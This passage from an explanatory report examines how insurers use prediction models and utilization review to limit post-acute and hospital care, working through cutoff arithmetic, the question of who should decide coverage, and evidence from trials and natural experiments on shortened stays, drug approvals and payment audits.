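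If Mrs. Dolan developed a wound infection on day 13 that needed daily intravenous antibiotics, that would be an exception of this kind. It would show up in a laboratory test, and the treatment would require a nurse. Her broken hip is not an exception, since a model of recovery after hip surgery already takes it into account. A therapist's feeling that she is "not ready" might also be correct, but a reviewer would have less reason to trust it.

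Grove and Meehl's calculation counts every disagreement between a professional and a rule, including those in which the professional merely weighed the same facts inconsistently. They accept that deliberate exceptions might be right more often than not, without this showing in the total because careless ones are counted with them. They advised allowing exceptions but setting a high threshold for them, and in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the question. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) reports that a later study, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), found that many judges do worse when they override an algorithm's recommendation.

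Dawes and colleagues preferred to put the professional's knowledge into the formula. If therapists think a patient's confidence on the stairs matters, they can rate it, and the data will show whether it does. This answers much of the complaint that formulas leave out what clinicians see. It doesn't help with rare events, which appear too seldom in the data for anyone to estimate their effect.

### What past patients received

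Clinicians often object that statistics describe groups and cannot apply to a unique patient. Grove and Meehl answer with the example of a patient who asks how often an operation succeeds. A physician who replied that the patient was unique and that percentages made no difference would be evading the question. Their argument holds when a choice depends on an unknown future. But Mrs. Dolan's coverage on day 16 depends largely on whether she needs daily skilled care that day, and by then someone can examine her. A statistical forecast made when she arrived may be more accurate than the one her physician made at the same time, and still be less accurate than an examination on day 16.

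A model may also predict the wrong outcome. Researchers can record parole violations, grades and deaths, so they could check predictions of them. No one records how many days of nursing care a patient needed, only how many days she stayed, and copayments and facilities' profits also influence the length of her stay. A model trained on these records could predict stays very well but estimate need badly, and testing it against other stays would not reveal the problem.

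The best-known example of a mismatched target is a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used in the 2010s to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* that it predicted patients' costs rather than their medical needs. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, but at the same score Black patients were considerably sicker, because the health system had spent less on Black patients with the same illnesses. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to include a measure of health, most of the bias disappeared.

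Cost and length of stay share a weakness as prediction targets, since each measures care that someone agreed to provide or pay for, which may differ from the care the patient needed. Whether nH Predict has this weakness depends on what it was trained to predict.

### Stopping payment at the predicted day

Even a model that predicts the right thing can make a bad rule. In this invented example, the days patients need in a skilled nursing facility have a standard deviation of 10, and a model explains 30 percent of the variance. The remaining 70 percent is error, with a standard deviation of 10 × √0.70, or about 8.4 days. The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, so the model is unbiased, and patients stay for as long as the plan pays.

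The plan now stops paying on the predicted day. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, half of the patients need longer than predicted. They lose about 6.7 days each on average, because the average size of an error is about 0.8 times the standard deviation. The other half get about 6.7 days more than they need. The errors cancel across all patients, which is what "unbiased" means, but Mrs. Dolan cannot use another patient's extra days. In practice, some patients recover much more slowly than the rest, so a model that predicts the average stay would probably cut fewer than half of stays short, but by more days each.

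A better model makes the losses smaller but does not change how many patients have them. The table shows the result for several versions of the rule.

| Variance the model explains | When payment stops | Patients who lose needed days | Average loss among them | Unneeded days paid for, averaged over all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Predicted day | 50% | 6.7 days | 3.3 |
| 60% | Predicted day | 50% | 5.0 days | 2.5 |
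| 90% | Predicted day | 50% | 2.5 days | 1.3 |
| 30% | 7 days after it | 20% | 4.7 days | 7.9 |
| 30% | 7 days before it | 80% | 9.9 days | 0.9 |
| 30% | Predicted day, if past stays were 3 days too short | 64% | 7.9 days | 2.1 |
| 90% | Predicted day, if past stays were 3 days too short | 83% | 4.0 days | 0.3 |

The last two rows combine this rule with a target that doesn't match what patients need. If past patients left three days before they should have, perhaps because of the copayment, a model trained on their stays will predict three days too few on average. Making the model better at predicting those stays then raises the share of patients who lose needed days from 64 to 83 percent, although each loses fewer. A model that predicted those stays perfectly would cut every patient's stay short by three days.

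### The two kinds of error

Ending coverage on the predicted day makes sense only if refusing a needed day does exactly as much harm as paying for an unneeded one. For most patients, refusing a needed day probably does more harm. An unneeded day wastes several hundred dollars and keeps someone in a facility who could be at home. A patient who loses a needed day may fall, go back to hospital or never walk unaided again.

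Suppose that wrongly refusing a day is four times as bad as wrongly paying for one. If *p* is the chance that the patient needs another day, paying for it is better when 4 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is when *p* is above 20 percent. In general, the threshold is 1 / (1 + *r*), where *r* is the harm of a wrong refusal divided by the harm of a wrong payment. On the predicted day *p* is 50 percent, so the plan should keep paying. With the model that explains 30 percent of the variance, *p* does not fall to 20 percent until about seven days later, and the plan would pay for 7.9 unneeded days per patient. A better model needs a smaller margin, about five days if it explains 60 percent of the variance and less than three if it explains 90 percent.

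The same threshold determines when a right to override is worth having. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that a person's extra knowledge has value only if it could change the decision. A therapist may know that Mrs. Dolan will need 30 days and not 25, but that doesn't help decide whether to pay for day 17. They tested this on 500 chest X-rays, with a model and five radiologists who each looked for five conditions. When the two kinds of error were treated as equally bad, the X-rays on which a radiologist's reading improved the prediction most also tended to be those on which it improved the decision most. With the same model, radiologists and images, this link disappeared when missing a disease was treated as five times as bad as a false alarm.

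Grove and Meehl's arithmetic treats the two errors as equally harmful, so an override is worth allowing only if it is right more than half the time. But if ending care too early does four times as much harm as continuing it too long, a clinician's request for another day is worth granting even if such requests are right only 30 percent of the time. A reviewer who wants to stop payment before the rule does should be at least 80 percent sure that the patient no longer needs care. The case for a right to override is therefore much stronger for clinicians who ask for more days than for payers who want fewer.

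An examination can also avoid much of the cost of a cautious rule. Suppose 100 patients have reached the predicted day, 50 of them still need care, and a therapist judges 80 percent of each group correctly. She asks for more days for 40 of the patients who need them and ten who don't. If the plan follows her advice, ten patients wrongly lose coverage, instead of the 50 who would if it ended for everyone that day, and ten get days they don't need. The plan can still use the prediction to decide when to have someone examine the patient.

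This works only if the therapist's requests differ between patients. Her facility may profit from every extra day, and if it requests more days for all 100 patients, the plan learns nothing from the requests. Meehl's conditions for a broken leg help here because a payer can ask for a fact that someone else could check, such as how many helpers Mrs. Dolan needs to get from bed to chair.

### Who should have the final say

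A plan that chooses its own cutoff has a reason to weigh the errors differently than its members would. It pays the full cost of an unneeded day but may bear only part of the harm from a wrongly refused one, chiefly the hospital bill if the patient gets worse. Suppose an unneeded day costs the plan four times as much as a wrongly refused one. The cutoff that minimizes its costs is then seven days before the predicted day, and 80 percent of patients lose days they need. The plan can do this without altering the predictions of an accurate, unbiased model, so an audit of the model would not find the bias in the cutoff.

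Giving the facility the final say would create the opposite problem. Economists call this kind of choice delegation. A principal either acts on its own information or leaves the decision to someone who knows more but may want something else. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) shows that delegating a yes-or-no decision is best only if the principal would make the same choice as the agent after seeing what the agent knows. If Medicare is the principal, neither the facility nor the plan meets this condition, because Medicare would not pay for every day a facility wants to bill or refuse every day a plan would rather not pay for. Xu also finds that involving a human whose aims differ from the principal's can lead to worse decisions than leaving the human out.

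Athey, Bryan and Gans show in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that authority can be worth giving to a person because it motivates that person to find things out. A therapist who knows that payment will end on day 16 whatever she writes has less reason to measure carefully how Mrs. Dolan walks. But the person who formally holds a decision may not control it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), as summarised in *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), argue that real authority belongs to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. If software proposes the end date and selects the facts a medical director reads before signing a denial, she may have little more than formal authority.

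These arguments favour splitting the decision. A plan can build the model, since it has the data and a reason to make it accurate. Someone who gains from neither kind of error should choose the cutoff and decide disputed exceptions. Medicare is the obvious candidate to set the cutoff, though it isn't entirely neutral because it has a budget to protect. When the clinician and the plan disagree, an independent reviewer could examine the patient. That would cost more than reviewing the patient's file, and would be worth the money only where a wrong decision does serious harm.

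How cautious the cutoff should be depends on the ratio of the two harms, and the four-to-one ratio used here is a guess. If patients who lose the extra days recover just as well at home, the ratio is close to zero and payment should stop well before the predicted day.

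## Trials and controlled comparisons of hospital review

Researchers can measure the harm done by refusing a hospital day by comparing patients whose care a payer reviewed with similar patients whose care it did not review. Few had done so when the Institute of Medicine looked for evidence in 1989. Its committee found mostly marketing material, press releases and reports that review companies had written for their clients, nearly all about hospital days and costs. It found no empirical research on whether private insurers' reviews affected the quality of care.

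### Hospital days before and after review

Review companies usually compared a client's hospital use before and after review began. One showed the committee that people covered by a large food and chemical company used 579 hospital days per 1,000 members in the year before review, 486 in the first year of review and 389 in the second. Deere & Company reported a 21 percent drop in hospital days over 36 months and estimated that it saved $11 for every dollar it spent on review.

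Hospital use was falling in those years anyway. Surgeons were doing more operations without an overnight stay, Medicare had changed how it paid hospitals, and hospital days among Americans under 65 had been dropping since the late 1970s. In a before-and-after comparison, the whole decline looks like an effect of review. Deere had also added health maintenance organisations to its employees' insurance options in 1980, and its staff had visited hospitals to discuss how much care they were providing.

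Studies with a comparison group found smaller effects. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Massachusetts began offering a plan option that included hospital review in 1984. By 1985, its subscribers used 24 percent fewer hospital days than the traditional plan's subscribers had used in 1983. Subscribers who stayed in the traditional plan used 12 percent fewer, so about half of the apparent reduction would probably have happened without review. Aetna compared 122,299 employees under review with 296,519 who were not. Admissions fell by nearly 8 percent in the reviewed group and 1 percent in the other. Hospital days fell by about 4 percent and 2 percent, respectively.

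The most careful of these studies, by Feldstein, Wickizer and colleagues, used one insurer's claims from 1984 to 1986 and adjusted for differences in employees, benefits and local markets. They estimated that review cut admissions by 13 percent, hospital days by 11 percent and total medical spending by 6 percent. Review lowered costs once but had little effect on how fast they grew afterwards.

The savings came from employee groups that had used a lot of hospital care before review began. Review may have had more waste to remove in those groups. But employers are also more likely to buy review after a year of unusually high bills, and bills tend to fall after such a year even without review. Adjusting for the employees' age or benefits does not remove that problem.

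A study of Blue Cross plans from 1980 to 1986 linked continued-stay review to lower payments for hospital stays but higher payments for outpatient care, with no statistically significant change in the total. People in the industry told the committee that actuaries at first cut premiums by 5 to 10 percent for employers that adopted review, but that cuts of 1 to 5 percent had become more common.

### A trial with sham reviews

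Rosenberg, Allen and colleagues avoided most of these problems by running a randomized trial (*Effect of Utilization Review in a Fee-for-Service Health Insurance Plan*, 1995). Earlier studies had shown that hospital use fell after review began, but not how much of the fall the reviewers caused. Reviewers could reduce hospital use by, for example, moving operations to outpatient clinics, having patients complete tests before admission, or replacing the end of a hospital stay with care at home.

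The trial took place within a single plan that paid physicians and hospitals for each service. The plan reviewed requests for 3,702 members and automatically approved requests for another 3,743 after a sham review. The plan, rather than employers or patients, assigned members to the groups, so employers with high bills could not end up concentrated in one group. Any national decline in hospital use would also affect both groups equally.

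Over eight months, members under real review had fewer diagnostic and surgical procedures. Review made no clear difference to how often they entered hospital or how long they stayed, and it did not measurably reduce the plan's spending. The trial's results are surprising because review companies had until recently concentrated on the site, timing and length of care, not on whether a patient needed a particular procedure, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (1989).

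The plan approved every request for members of the sham group, but physicians who expected a review would have had the same reason to shorten requests for members of either group. The trial therefore measured the effect of the reviewers' questions and refusals, but not the effect of any caution that physicians showed in advance. To measure that caution as well, a plan would have to tell some physicians beforehand that it would approve whatever they ordered.

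UnitedHealthcare used this evidence when it stopped overruling physicians in 1999. A trial in which review saved little is a good argument for approving requests automatically, but a weaker one for announcing the change, because physicians may then start requesting more care.

The trial was also much too small to show whether review affects deaths. If two in every 1,000 members of such a plan died within eight months, each group would have about seven deaths, and a difference of three or four could easily be due to chance. At the usual 5 percent significance level, a trial would need about 11,700 members in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the death rate, and about 215,000 for the same chance of detecting a 20 percent increase. A trial limited to people like Mrs. Dolan, who are old and have just had surgery, could be far smaller because more of them die.

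No one appears to have published a randomized trial of prior authorization or AI-assisted coverage review from 2024 through 2026. Researchers have often relied on before-and-after comparisons. *Strategies for utilisation management of hospital services*, a 2022 systematic review, includes a study that measured transfusions in the United States after a programme began reviewing them in advance. Plasma use fell from 66.7 units per 1,000 discharged patients in the first year to 46.9 in the fourth, but the study had no comparison group.

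### Low refusal rates and the sentinel effect

Reviewers refused very few requests to admit a patient. In *Effects of Utilization Management on Patterns of Hospital-Care*, Wickizer and Lessler (1998) examined reviews of 49,654 privately insured adults from 1989 to 1993. Fewer than 1 percent were refused care at admission or had to receive it as outpatients. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate was about as low, and Archelle Georgiou complained that the company was paying "to say 'yes'", according to California Healthline's *UNITEDHEALTH*.

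Review may save money even when it refuses few requests, because physicians may ask for less when they know someone will check. This is called the sentinel effect. For example, a surgeon who expects a refusal for an extra night before an operation may stop requesting it, so the insurer avoids paying for the night without recording a denial. The 13 percent drop in admissions that Feldstein and Wickizer's group estimated is far larger than a refusal rate below 1 percent could produce, which is consistent with the sentinel effect. But the two figures come from different periods, and the 13 percent estimate may partly reflect other differences between employers who bought review and those who did not.

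Review may also change how physicians treat all their patients, even those not under review. The Institute of Medicine compared this to herd immunity, in which vaccinated people help protect the unvaccinated. One insurer's programme to move surgery out of inpatient wards supports the idea. Inpatient surgery rates fell first among the insurer's own patients and later began to fall among other payers' patients, though the gap lasted several years. If such spillover is common, comparing reviewed with unreviewed patients understates the effect of review, because the unreviewed patients' physicians are also responding to it.

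Refusal rates can also be low because reviewers are lenient. In a 1997 study by Kleinman, Boyd and Heritage, described in Relias Media's *URs may not adhere to criteria, study finds*, the written criteria supported 29 percent of proposed operations, but reviewers recommended 78 percent, including every operation the criteria supported. The comparison does not show whether the reviewers or the criteria were right about the patients. But a payer could make review much stricter without changing its criteria, by removing the reviewers' discretion. Software that applied the same criteria literally would have refused 71 percent of the proposals instead of 22 percent.

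Surveys of physicians can in principle detect requests that were never made. Psychiatric News' *Utilization Review Drives Treatment Plan Alterations* describes a survey in which psychiatrists had changed the treatment plans of 31.5 percent of patients whose care was subject to insurers' controls, against 15.5 percent of other patients. Despite the headline, the changes were associated with other controls, such as restrictions on medications, and not with utilization review itself. The survey relied on what psychiatrists remembered and chose to report.

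The sentinel effect makes both harm and savings hard to detect. One early study followed Medicare patients whose proposed admissions were not approved and found no evidence of appreciable harm, but it left out patients whose physicians decided not to request approval. In a 1989 American Medical Association survey, almost a third of responding physicians believed that delayed or refused approval had made some of their patients worse. Only 30 percent of the physicians approached had replied, and those with a grievance were probably more likely to do so.

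### Shortened stays and readmissions

Reviewers rarely refused admission, but they often approved fewer days than the physician requested. Wickizer and Lessler calculated that reviewers cut 25,197 requested days in total, 83 percent of them through continued-stay review. Mental health patients were 5.7 percent of the sample but accounted for 54.7 percent of the days cut. On average, they lost nearly five days each, compared with about a quarter of a day for other patients. The programme also became stricter between 1990 and 1993, as the number of approved days fell by 15 to 50 percent, depending on the type of admission.

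Wickizer and Lessler then asked whether patients who lost days were more likely to return to hospital. They compared more than 2,000 privately insured psychiatric patients, all of whom had been reviewed, by the gap between the days their physicians requested and the days the insurer approved. Patients whose stays reviewers had restricted were more likely to be readmitted, according to *Annotated Bibliography for Managed Behavioral Health Care 1989-1999*, a US government publication. In contrast, a 1995 study by Frank and Brookmeyer, also summarised there, linked advance approval to both shorter episodes and fewer returns to hospital among employees of large companies treated in hospital for depression and related illnesses.

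Lessler and Wickizer (2000), in *The impact of utilization management on readmissions among patients with cardiovascular disease*, repeated the analysis with 4,326 reviews of patients with heart and blood vessel disease, 2,813 for medical treatment and 1,513 for procedures such as bypass surgery. Reviewers shortened 17 percent of the medical stays and 19 percent of the procedure stays. Within 60 days, 9.5 percent of the medical patients and 12.3 percent of the procedure patients were readmitted.

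Losing days made no difference to readmission among the medical patients. Among patients who had procedures, those who lost two or more days were 2.6 times as likely to return as those who lost none. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 5.1, so the harm could be modest or very large, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

*Reducing Length of Stay Increases Cardiac Patient Readmissions* (Hoffman, 2000) reported no significant increase in readmissions for procedure patients who lost a single day. The confidence interval ran from 0.72 to 2.80, which includes both a fall of 28 percent and almost a tripling, so the result does not show whether losing one day is safe. More than 87 percent of the readmitted patients returned with a cardiovascular diagnosis, which makes it less likely that they came back for unrelated reasons. The pattern was similar at 30 days but was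 not statistically significant, because few patients had returned by then.

The main difficulty is confounding by severity, in which how ill patients are affects both their care and their outcomes. A reviewer can cut two days only when a surgeon has asked for at least two more than the reviewer thinks necessary. Surgeons probably ask for long stays mostly when patients have complications, and those patients are more likely to return to the hospital however long they stay. But reviewers may also leave the sickest patients' stays alone, in which case the study would understate the harm. Hoffman notes that the researchers had no information about the patients' clinical condition, so they could not tell which of these happened.

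Severity distorts simple comparisons of long and short stays even more, because sicker psychiatric patients stay longer and return more often, which can make longer stays look harmful. Figueroa, Harman and Engberg (2004), in *Use of Claims Data*, tried to avoid this with an instrumental variable, something that affects how long a patient stays but has no other connection to whether she returns. They used the average length of psychiatric stays in the hospital's zip code. Two equally ill patients will tend to stay for different lengths of time if one enters a hospital where most people leave after five days and the other enters one where most leave after eight.

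Among 5,735 privately insured patients in 1997 and 1998, an ordinary analysis suggested that leaving after three days instead of four raised the expected number of readmissions within 30 days from 0.135 to 0.144 per patient. The instrumental-variable analysis estimated a larger increase, from 0.090 to 0.136, or about 50 percent. Cutting a stay from seven days to six raised expected readmissions by 17.5 percent, so losing a day mattered more in the shorter stay.

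The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Patients in the sample averaged about seven days in hospital and 0.145 readmissions, yet the model with the instrument predicts only 0.040 readmissions for a seven-day stay. The method also fails if hospitals with short stays differ in other ways that affect readmission, such as how well they arrange care after discharge. The researchers found no link between the local average stay and the measures of illness they had, but they could not rule out a link with unmeasured illness.

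Figueroa and his colleagues considered Wickizer and Lessler's psychiatric study less vulnerable to confounding than most because an outside reviewer had shortened the stays. But reviewers cut days after reading about the patient, not at random, so illness could still influence which stays they shortened.

Readmission also misses harm to patients who get worse at home without returning to hospital or who die soon after discharge. A larger version of Rosenberg's trial could count these outcomes, but comparing all reviewed patients with all unreviewed ones might still miss harm concentrated in a few. Suppose that 12 percent of procedure patients are normally readmitted within 60 days, that review takes two or more hospital days away from one patient in 20, and that this makes those patients 2.6 times as likely to return at any given time. About 28 percent of them would be readmitted, but the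 rate for the whole reviewed group would rise only from 12 to 12.8 percent. A trial would need about 27,000 procedure patients in each group to detect that difference reliably.

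## Natural experiments on shorter stays, drug approvals and payment audits

Trials of that size are expensive, so economists have looked for rules that happen to treat similar patients differently. In these natural experiments, patients end up in different groups because of a change in the law, the time of day or an arbitrary assignment, much as they would in a trial. The comparison is fair only if the grouping is unrelated to how ill the patients are.

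### Leaving hospital unstable

Medicare switched to a fixed payment per admission across the whole country in 1983, which left no unaffected patients to compare. Researchers at the policy institute RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, therefore compared patients treated before and after the change. *Effects of Medicare's Prospective Payment System on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Draper, Rogers and colleagues, 2006) summarises the project, which covered 16,758 Medicare patients at 300 hospitals in five states. Half were treated in 1981 and 1982 and half in 1985 and 1986. All had heart failure, a heart attack, pneumonia, a stroke or a broken hip. The researchers adjusted the results for how sick patients were on admission.

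Kahn, Keeler and colleagues (1990) reported in *Comparing Outcomes of Care Before and After Implementation* that stays fell by 24 percent among 14,012 patients with these conditions. Deaths in hospital fell from 16.1 to 12.6 percent, but that drop overstates any benefit of the new system, because patients who leave sooner have less time to die in hospital. The adjusted share who died within 180 days of admission is a fairer measure, and it fell only from 29.6 to 29.0 percent. Rogers, Draper and colleagues (1990), in *Quality of Care Before and After Implementation*, also examined subgroups of patients and hospitals and trends over time, and concluded that the change had not affected mortality.

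But the share of patients who left hospital while still unstable rose by 3 percentage points, or 22 percent, and the number who went home unstable rose by 43 percent. Of the patients who left unstable, 16 percent died within 90 days, compared with 10 percent of the others. Some of that gap must reflect how ill they were, since unstable patients are at greater risk wherever they are. Draper and colleagues say the seriousness of the problem is debatable because total deaths fell. But hospital care was already improving before 1983, and without a comparison group no one can tell whether deaths would have fallen further under the old payment system.

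If leaving early caused the whole gap, three more unstable discharges per 100 patients, each with a 6-percentage-point higher risk of death, would add about 1.8 deaths per 1,000 patients, or 1,800 per million. Nearly 300 of every 1,000 patients died within 180 days anyway, so a small improvement in treatment would have hidden the extra deaths.

The new payment system raised the average price paid to some hospitals and lowered it for others, which allowed the economist David Cutler to compare them. In *The Incidence of Adverse Medical Outcomes Under Prospective Payments* (1995), he found that where prices fell, a greater share of deaths came in hospital or soon after discharge. The difference had disappeared one to two years after discharge, so some patients apparently died earlier, but by no more than a year or two. He also found that losing payment for additional treatment increased readmissions.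 The RAND team had found no change in readmissions for any of its five conditions, so that effect remains in doubt.

### Born just after midnight

Insurers usually count hospital days by the number of midnights a patient spends there. A baby born at 11:55 p.m. reaches the first midnight after five minutes, while one born at 12:05 a.m. reaches it after almost a full day. If an insurer covers a set number of days, the second baby can stay a night longer. *After Midnight* (Almond and Doyle, 2011) uses this rule to study every birth in California from 1991 to 2002, including nearly 100,000 within 20 minutes of midnight. Mothers who gave birth just before and just after midnight were the same age on average and had very similar schooling and prenatal care.

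About one in four babies born after midnight stayed an extra night. As a group, babies born after midnight were no less likely than those born before it to return to hospital within 28 days, or to die within 28 days or a year. The result was the same before and after August 1997, when California required insurers to cover 48 hours. Before the law, the extra night mostly lengthened very short stays, so any protection from a second day in hospital should have been easiest to see then.

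The estimated effect of a longer stay depends on which times of birth are compared. An earlier study by Malkin, Broder and Keeler compared births in different four-hour blocks of the day and found that longer stays reduced readmissions. Almond and Doyle got the same result when they used that method on the California births. But the mix of births differed between blocks. Caesareans made up 30 percent of births between 8 a.m. and noon, against 14 percent between midnight and 4 a.m.

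The estimates don't rule out some harm from shorter stays. Before the 1997 law, the 95 percent confidence interval for deaths within 28 days included a rate 5 percent lower among babies born after midnight. Only a quarter of those babies stayed longer, so a fall of that size would mean roughly a 20 percent fall among those who did. The extra nights would then have cost about $2 million per life saved, close to the $1.9 million value of a life in one cited study.

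The finding applies only to babies whose length of stay depended on how an insurer counted days. Very sick babies stayed much longer and some families left early, whatever the time of birth. Almond and Doyle also describe a 2009 study by Evans and Garthwaite, which found that the extra time required by minimum-stay laws did not help most babies but substantially helped those whose characteristics already made a long stay likely.

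### When a drug needs approval

Private plans run Medicare's drug benefit, Part D, and choose which drugs need prior authorization. People with low incomes pay almost nothing for covered drugs. If they do not choose a plan, Medicare assigns them one at random from those that charge them no premium. In New York in 2009, six of the nine such plans covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor, and two of the six required prior authorization for it. Random assignment could therefore determine whether a patient's physician had to ask permission.

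*Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) used this lottery, with data up to 2015, to study people whose old plan had closed or begun charging them a premium. Of these people, 91 percent stayed in the plan Medicare assigned. Requiring approval for a drug reduced the share of people who took it by 26.9 percent. About half of the patients who went without the drug took another from the same class, and the rest took none.

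Most of these patients had probably not been refused. The researchers could not see requests or denials, so they assumed that plans refused 4 percent of requests, a middling figure among published rates of 1.5 to 15 percent. Of every 100 patients who would have used the drug if it needed no approval, about 73 still get it. At a 4 percent refusal rate, that means physicians requested the drug for 76 patients, plans refused three, and no one asked for the other 24. Even if plans refused 15 percent of requests, 14 of the 27 patients who went without the drug would have done so because no one requested it. This is the sentinel effect again, but patients can cause it as well as physicians. In an industry survey that Brot and colleagues cite, 83 percent of requests began only after the patient had tried to fill the prescription. Brot and colleagues suggest that some patients who learn at the pharmacy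 that they need approval never go back to their physician.

Sicker patients were somewhat more likely to lose the restricted drug, but far more likely to replace it. Among those with five or more chronic conditions, 79 percent of the lost use shifted to a substitute, compared with 38 percent among those with none. That is reassuring if the healthier patients needed the drug less, but it could also mean that patients get a second prescription if they see a physician often and go without if they don't. Approval requirements reduced use less for types of drug with large known benefits, such as heart drugs and antidepressants, which suggests they were partly well targeted. They reduced use more among older and non-white patients.

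Requiring approval saved $96 per person a year, or 3.6 percent of drug spending, and cost about $10 in paperwork. The researchers estimated how much patients valued the drugs they went without, based on how other people's drug use changed when their copayments disappeared. If the patients who went without valued the drugs least, the loss was about $56 a year per person in the programme. If the requirement deterred patients at random, the loss was $207, more than double the net savings. Whether the restriction is worthwhile therefore depends on which patients it deters.

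The effect of prior approval on health is unknown. Brot and colleagues estimated how deaths over a year would change if a plan required approval for every drug a person had taken the year before, rather than for none of them. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 20 percent fall to a 14 percent rise. The researchers also simulated requiring approval for every drug that plans then covered without it. About 91 percent of the patients deterred from those drugs would take nothing instead, and the paperwork would cost more than the requirement saved.

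### Audits of hospital admissions

In 2011 traditional Medicare told four private firms, each covering one region, to look for unnecessary hospital admissions and reclaim the payments. Each firm kept 9 to 12.5 percent of what it recovered. Its software flagged suspicious bills, and a nurse or billing specialist then read the patient's records. The firms found no error in 57 percent of the records their staff read that year and demanded repayment for 37 percent.

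Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, compared neighbouring hospitals on opposite sides of the borders between audit regions, where one firm audited more aggressively than the other. When a hospital's audit rate was one percentage point higher, its admissions fell by about 2 percent. Medicare saved $24 to $29 for every dollar it spent on audits, mostly from admissions that hospitals stopped making. The audits also led more hospitals to install software that checks a patient's record against payers' rules and tells staff, while the patient is still there, whether an admission would count as necessary. Admissions did not recover when Medicare cut back the audits in 2014, perhaps because hospitals kept the software.

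To look for harm, Shi used a 2013 rule that stopped auditors from questioning the necessity of a stay that lasted past two midnights, counted from the patient's arrival in the emergency department. Someone who arrived at 12:30 a.m. was less likely to reach a second midnight than someone who came an hour earlier, so admitting the later patient was riskier for the hospital. Among Medicare patients who reached Florida emergency departments between 9 p.m. and 3 a.m., the rule reduced the admission rate of those who came after midnight by 0.7 percentage points. The share kept in the hospital under observation, without being admitted, rose by the same amount, and the share sent straight home did not change.

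Patients of moderate severity were up to 25 percent less likely to be admitted, yet they did not return to hospital more often within 30 days. The Florida records do not record deaths. Shi found no sign of extra deaths in Medicare claims data, but treats that evidence as only suggestive because the claims identify emergency visits unreliably. Nearly all the affected patients stayed in hospital under another label, so the result is weak evidence of what would have happened if they had gone home.

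### Care after the hospital

Post-acute care is the more relevant setting for patients like Mrs. Dolan. Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney studied long-term care hospitals, which treat very ill patients for weeks at a time. Medicare paid these hospitals about $13,500 more once a stay reached a set number of days. Discharges rose sharply just after that day, and the extra patients discharged were relatively healthy. They found no compelling evidence that the payment rule affected deaths, although many patients in these hospitals die. The rule's effect on when patients left is another reason not to treat past stays as a measure of need.

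Comparing Medicare Advantage with traditional Medicare cannot by itself show the effect of insurers' limits on this care, because beneficiaries choose between the two. Someone who expects to need a lot of care may avoid a plan that requires approval, so differences in recovery after a broken hip may reflect who joined. The plan also influences which facility a member uses and what happens after she leaves, so even a comparison of identical patients would not isolate the effect of refusing to cover days.

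Readmission is an especially unreliable measure here because a plan can also review the readmission. If it persuades hospitals to keep returning members under observation instead of admitting them, as the audits did in traditional Medicare, its readmission rate falls without anyone being healthier. Deaths are harder to miscount but are a crude test of rehabilitation. The most useful outcome would be whether patients can walk, wash and dress some months later, measured the same way for those who entered a facility and those who went home. A plan could allow a fair comparison by dropping its approval requirement in some counties before others.

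### Why some limits did no measurable harm

| Rule | Who researchers compared | What changed for patients | What they found | Did a payer refuse care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment per admission (Kahn and colleagues; Draper and colleagues) | Patients before and after 1983 | Stays 24% shorter | No rise in deaths, but 22% more left unstable | No, hospitals shortened stays |
| Counting days by midnights (Almond and Doyle) | Babies born just before and just after midnight | One baby in four stayed a night longer | No effect on readmission or death | No, coverage ended on a set day |
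| Approval for drugs (Brot and colleagues) | People randomly assigned to different plans | 27% fewer took the drug, and half of those took no substitute | Effect on health unclear | Sometimes, but more often no one asked |
| Audits of admissions (Shi) | Neighbouring hospitals, and arrivals before and after midnight | Observation instead of admission | No rise in returns within 30 days | Only afterwards, at the hospital's expense |
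| Higher payment after a set day (Einav and colleagues) | Discharges around that day | Discharge delayed until the payment rose | No clear effect on deaths | No |

Only the drug rule allowed a payer to refuse care in advance. The audits also led to denials, but only after patients had received the care. The other three policies changed what hospitals earned or how many days insurers covered, without review of individual patients. None of these studies follows patients who went without care because a payer refused their physician's request.

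Researchers detected no harm among patients in long-term care hospitals, who are among the sickest in the country, or among newborns, who are mostly healthy. Frailty alone therefore does not explain where harm appeared. In both cases, clinicians or hospitals could decide whom the rule affected. The healthier long-term patients left first, and sick babies stayed regardless of when they were born. Almond and Doyle took their result as a sign that physicians can tell which newborns need a longer stay. Hospitals facing audits likewise kept admitting the most severe cases.

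Physicians also chose whom to discharge under the fixed payment, and more of their patients left the hospital in unstable condition. But the fixed payment led hospitals to shorten the average stay by about a quarter, while the audits removed a few percent of admissions. A small cut can be limited to patients who benefit little from hospital care, but larger cuts eventually affect patients who still need it.

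Substitutes for the withheld care probably mattered as well. Patients whom hospitals stopped admitting usually still got a hospital bed, and half of those who went without a restricted drug took another drug instead. After 1983, some patients moved to nursing facilities, but many more went home in unstable condition, and their families had to do the nurses' work. Any harm from drug approval rules would most likely appear among patients who took no substitute, but the data on deaths were too imprecise to show it.

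The findings differ partly because researchers measured different things. If the RAND team had counted only deaths and readmissions, fixed payment would have looked as harmless as the midnight rule. Detailed clinical information about each patient allowed the team to identify unstable discharges. The California birth records don't show whether a baby went home feeding poorly, and the Florida data show only whether a patient came back.

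The five studies differ in too many ways to show how much each of these factors matters. The clinicians' role matters most for coverage decisions, because it changes when a reviewer ends a stay. Among Lessler and Wickizer's heart patients, readmission after a procedure was more common when reviewers had cut two or more days, though how sick the patients were may explain some of that. Evidence that hospitals can safely choose whom to send home sooner is weak support for a payer that ends Mrs. Dolan's coverage over her therapist's objection.

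### The few inside the average

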